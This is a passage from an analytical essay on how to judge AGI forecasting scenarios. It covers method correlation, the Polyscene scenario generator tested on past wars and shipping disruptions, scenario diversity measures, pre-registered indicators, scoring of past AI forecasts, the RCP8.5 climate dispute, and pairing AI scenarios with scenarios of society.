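Close agreement would show that the method is reliable, but the teams could still share a blind spot. The same problem affects agreement between methods. Sarma and colleagues say that the move towards earlier AGI dates in surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models is a stronger signal because these methods are independent. Yet they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If n methods are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

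n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent methods. With three methods and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.5.

### Coverage and the Polyscene experiment

A set of scenarios also fails a coverage test if something important happens that none of them includes. The test means little if the set excludes nothing. CFG's original 512 combinations include every possible set of answers to its nine yes-or-no questions, so no answers to those questions could have made the set fail.

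In October 2026, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, described software that generates scenarios and checked its output against past events. Planning software normally searches for a series of actions that achieves a goal. Polyscene has no goal and instead explores where a limited number of events could lead. An analyst first has to supply:

- the actors and what each of them wants
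- the events that could happen, with what each requires and what it changes
- the "drivers", whose final values distinguish one future from another
- the outcome that people currently expect

Polyscene then finds every combination of driver values it can reach within the limit and returns one story for each. It rejects stories in which actors do things for no reason or events are unconnected. It also rejects stories that end in the expected outcome or leave the user's main concerns unaffected.

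A simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis illustrates this. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. With up to three events, Polyscene finds two futures. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. Changing the order of events doesn't create a new scenario if the drivers end up the same.

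For a larger test, they modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. Each driver was whether a given pair of countries was at war, and the 15 pairs give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. With up to five events, Polyscene returned eight of these outcomes, involving wars between five pairs. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario went to war.

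If someone had picked five of the 15 pairs at random, the chance of including all three wars would have been

(5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 2.2%.

But that comparison is too easy, because the model started with only seven pairs marked as tense or hostile, including the three that went to war. Picking five of those seven at random would have included all three 29% of the time, so Polyscene did better than blind guessing but perhaps no better than someone who read the news in 2020.

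The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened. They used news data from before 2021 for the starting conditions, but hindsight could still have influenced which events and motives they included. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. A fair test would require them to publish a set of scenarios now and check it in 2031.

All three wars were under way at once in June 2025, but none of Polyscene's scenarios, which had up to seven events, included all three. In some scenarios, the events leading to war were also odd. In the one for Russia's invasion, Ukraine first asks Iran for help, although the model starts with those two countries hostile to each other. A planner could have used this scenario to prepare for the war, but would have been watching for the wrong warning signs.

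A second test covered four shipping routes. For the Suez Canal, Polyscene found the outcome in which shipping lines diverted for a long period, as they did after attacks in the Red Sea in late 2023. It missed the resulting shutdowns at European car factories because a shutdown needed at least six events in the model and the limit was five. For Panama, its scenario had ships going around South America, but the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across the country by rail. The model did not include a railway, so raising the limit on events would not have produced that outcome.

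A sudden AI takeover might take only a few steps, while a gradual loss of control could take dozens, so a limit on the number of events would favour sudden takeovers. Polyscene doesn't rank its stories by likelihood, but the limit still affects which futures an analyst sees.

### Measuring how different scenarios are

Polyscene measures diversity by counting the distinct outcomes on the drivers the analyst chose. Adding a trivial driver, such as which city hosts a peace conference, could therefore multiply the number of futures counted as different without adding information about the risk of war.

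A distance between scenarios has the same weakness. One could add up the features on which two scenarios differ, giving each feature i a weight wᵢ:

distance = Σ wᵢ × (1 if the scenarios differ on feature i, otherwise 0).

Take three AI scenarios:

| | Progress | Leading country | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | United States | Closed |
| B | Fast | China | Open |
| C | Slow | United States | Closed |

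With equal weights, A is closer to C (distance 1) than to B (distance 2). But a ministry planning to retrain workers might care only about the speed of progress, and would then treat A and B as the same scenario and C as a different one. A ministry worried about espionage could reasonably group A with C instead.

Nobody can measure whether a set of scenarios is usefully diverse without deciding which differences matter. That requires knowing what decision the scenarios are for, but not how the future will turn out. One measure is how much a government would lose if it chose the best policy for scenario A and scenario B happened instead. If it would lose nothing in that case or the reverse, it doesn't need both scenarios. This measure still relies on estimates of how well each policy would work, and it can't reveal a feature that everyone has overlooked. Having several groups choose the drivers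 separately would make such an oversight less likely.

### Indicators chosen in advance

Scenario writers can state beforehand what people should observe if the world is moving towards each scenario. This makes it harder to find convincing parallels afterwards. Such statements would have helped reviewers place Claude Mythos Preview in AI 2027's timeline. One reviewer matched it to a passage set in late 2025, and another to a model from early 2027.

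An indicator helps distinguish between scenarios only if it is more likely in some than in others. If an observation has a 90% chance in a fast scenario and a 30% chance in a slow one, seeing it triples the odds of the fast scenario relative to the slow one, whereas an observation with a 90% chance in both leaves those odds unchanged. Indicators also can't show that the list of scenarios is complete, because events could match one scenario for years and then depart from all of them.

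Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. The second condition needs a more precise definition, because a company could get a different percentage depending on whether it counts tasks, working hours or costs.

Test scores are easier to define but soon stop being useful. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. Later models clustered in the high 80s, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Companies may also have privileged access to tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only later. Private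 tests under independent control would make better indicators.

Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators as "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and spread to consumers at record speed, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. These are good reasons not to fix the response in advance, but governments can still decide in advance what to measure and promise to hold a review when it reaches a certain level.

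### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasts whose target dates have passed are the best available evidence about who understands the pace of AI. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI risk, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
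| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern roughly threefold. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

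They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models' ability to act on their own. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of those medians is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show that good forecasts of test scores don't guarantee good forecasts of danger ratings.

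People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on short-range forecasts, so those scores can't settle which group is right about the longer term.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts, though events have moved somewhat more slowly than it predicted.

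Some forecasts were far off. Most forecasters on LEAP's panel expected AI to reach 3-hour tasks, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes the computer-checked proof. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

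Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress should clearly raise their forecasts. It is less clear how much more to trust those who predicted faster progress. Test scores, task lengths and revenue rose together, so being right about several of them may reflect one correct judgement about the general pace. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will also look best in a period of rapid progress. Todd's comparison would be more informative if it also covered years in which AI fell short of expectations.

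### What imagining scenarios does to forecasts

Tetlock's experiments with political experts suggest that scenario exercises can make forecasts worse. After an exercise on Canada's possible break-up, experts' probabilities summed to 158%. LeCompte reports that the effect was greater for experts than for non-specialists, and when scenarios described change or included more detail. It was also greater for "foxes", Tetlock's term for flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, than for "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory.

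The exercise was meant to open people's minds, but it did the most harm to foxes, who were already open-minded and are usually the better forecasters. When the researchers pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. Econlib (2006) notes that the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that did not happen, so it reduced accuracy as well as consistency.

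The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. If an expert gives four mutually exclusive futures 60%, 50%, 30% and 18%, totalling 158%, the corrected figures are 38%, 32%, 19% and 11%. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* found that making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then combining them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. This is the effect of both steps together, so correcting the totals alone might achieve much less. A structured method for comparing competing hypotheses did not make the analysts more accurate.

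These experiments are evidence against using scenarios to produce probabilities. Scenarios can still be useful for preparation, just as a fire drill can be worthwhile even if it makes people overestimate the chance of a fire. Project teams that want both could ask readers for probabilities before and after they read the scenarios, and publish the difference.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

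A scenario can help someone make a better decision whether or not it comes true, so researchers could test its usefulness without waiting for AGI. They have done little such testing even for ordinary business planning. Frith and Tapinos (2020) find that most of the literature explains how to plan with scenarios and asserts that it works, but rarely shows how a particular step produces a benefit. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls the evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgement "almost nonexistent".

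Success stories usually take the place of validation. In 2001, the delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops, reportedly because a scenario called "Brave New World" convinced its managers. The story is evidence that executives took the scenario seriously, but UPS might have bought the shops anyway, and other companies may have made bad purchases after equally vivid exercises.

Scenarios can also fail before they reach decision-makers. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, describe managers at an American transport company who enthusiastically discussed the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to senior executives. One engineer feared the scenarios would "come across as fiction". Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that scenarios benefit an organisation only when it links them to its other planning.

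Researchers could learn which features help by changing them one at a time. For example, they could give some officials two scenarios and others five, or add probabilities to only half of the copies, and have independent judges assess the resulting plans. This would cost little compared with writing the scenarios.

### Climate scenarios and the dispute over RCP8.5

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting with the early days of climate projection. Climate researchers have since seen how readers use scenarios and how accurate some of the projections were. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that readers would make up their own probabilities, and the later history of RCP8.5 suggests he was right to worry.

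RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. In it, human activity causes the Earth to trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Many studies presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year, pointing out that its total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real figure.

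RCP8.5 can closely match emissions up to 2020 and still be wrong about coal use in 2100, because the pathways differ little in their first 15 years. The early success of a detailed AI scenario is likewise weak evidence that its later predictions are right. RCP8.5 was still useful for studying the effects of extreme warming, but calling it "business as usual" presented a scenario as a forecast. It is also harder to evaluate because warnings about high emissions may have encouraged the policies and cheap renewable energy that made it less likely.

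Climate researchers can separate the question of how much people will emit from the question of how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, an advantage that AI researchers mostly lack. Another study led by Hausfather examined 17 past projections of warming and found that 14 were consistent with observations after correcting for differences between assumed and actual conditions, such as emissions. The models often represented the physics accurately even when their assumptions about society were wrong.

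AI researchers could similarly separate predictions of when AI will gain a capability from predictions of its effects. One claim might be that AI will handle month-long projects by 2028, and another that companies will cut a certain share of jobs if AI can handle such projects. The second would be testable even if the date were wrong. However, economics has no laws as dependable as those of physics, and a relationship that holds for today's AI might not hold for much more capable systems.

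### When society changes too

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, argue that nobody can understand the effects of AI by looking at the technology alone. They imagine that the atomic bomb had become possible in the early 1930s. Countries would have acquired it during the Great Depression, as Germany and Japan were becoming more aggressive, and the rest of the century would have looked very different. Depending on when it arrived, the bomb could have prevented a world war or made one far worse.

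Their remedy is to write one set of scenarios for AI and another for the society around it, then place each AI scenario in each society. Five AI scenarios and four societies would give 20 combinations. Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint about research on existential risk, which they found pays little attention to politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies.

The criticism is only partly fair to the scenario maps. CFG's parameters include international rivalry and a treaty, and one of the British scenarios has a conflict in East Asia that restricts the supply of chips. But most projects vary how society responds to AI and leave everything else much as it is today. CFG, for instance, set aside a global recession as an "upstream" cause. But a recession would affect how quickly people who lost their jobs to AI could find new ones, and whether a government could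 afford to help them.

The best reply is that holding society fixed is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of AI, especially over a few years. Suppose a given level of AI raises unemployment by 4 percentage points in a healthy economy and by 5 in a recession. A planner could study AI and the recession separately and lose little. If the figures were 4 and 12, the combination would need its own scenario. Planners could therefore start with today's society, change one condition at a time, and write a new scenario only when the change would alter their decision.

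This works less well for distant dates. The British scenarios end in 2030, when many of today's laws and institutions will probably still exist, but LEAP has asked experts about life expectancy in 2100. Over such a long period, wars, migration and new forms of government could matter as much as the speed of AI progress. The pairing method would at least make assumptions about these factors visible, though it can't show which assumptions are right. Virmajoki and Laakkonen acknowledge that there can be no direct evidence about a history that never happened, and this also applies to AI scenarios that don't come true.
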